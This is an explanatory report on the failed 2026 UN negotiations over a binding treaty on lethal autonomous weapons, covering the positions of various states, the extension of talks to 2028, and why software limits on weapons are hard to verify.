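By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members but far from consensus. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates at the review conference in November to move towards an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

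Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which they wanted negotiated within a year. More than 100 states favoured a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The attempt failed on 21 November, after an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections.

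The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement to talk for two more years. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the discussions will continue until 2028.

*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people. China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

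Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors once used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can do this for software. An inspector might confirm that a launcher's software caps it at two missiles, but an engineer could remove the cap with an update the next day. Physical limits, such as the number of missiles on a launcher or a separate cable to the firing circuit, would be easier to inspect.

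The states that want binding rules could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's agreement. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too.
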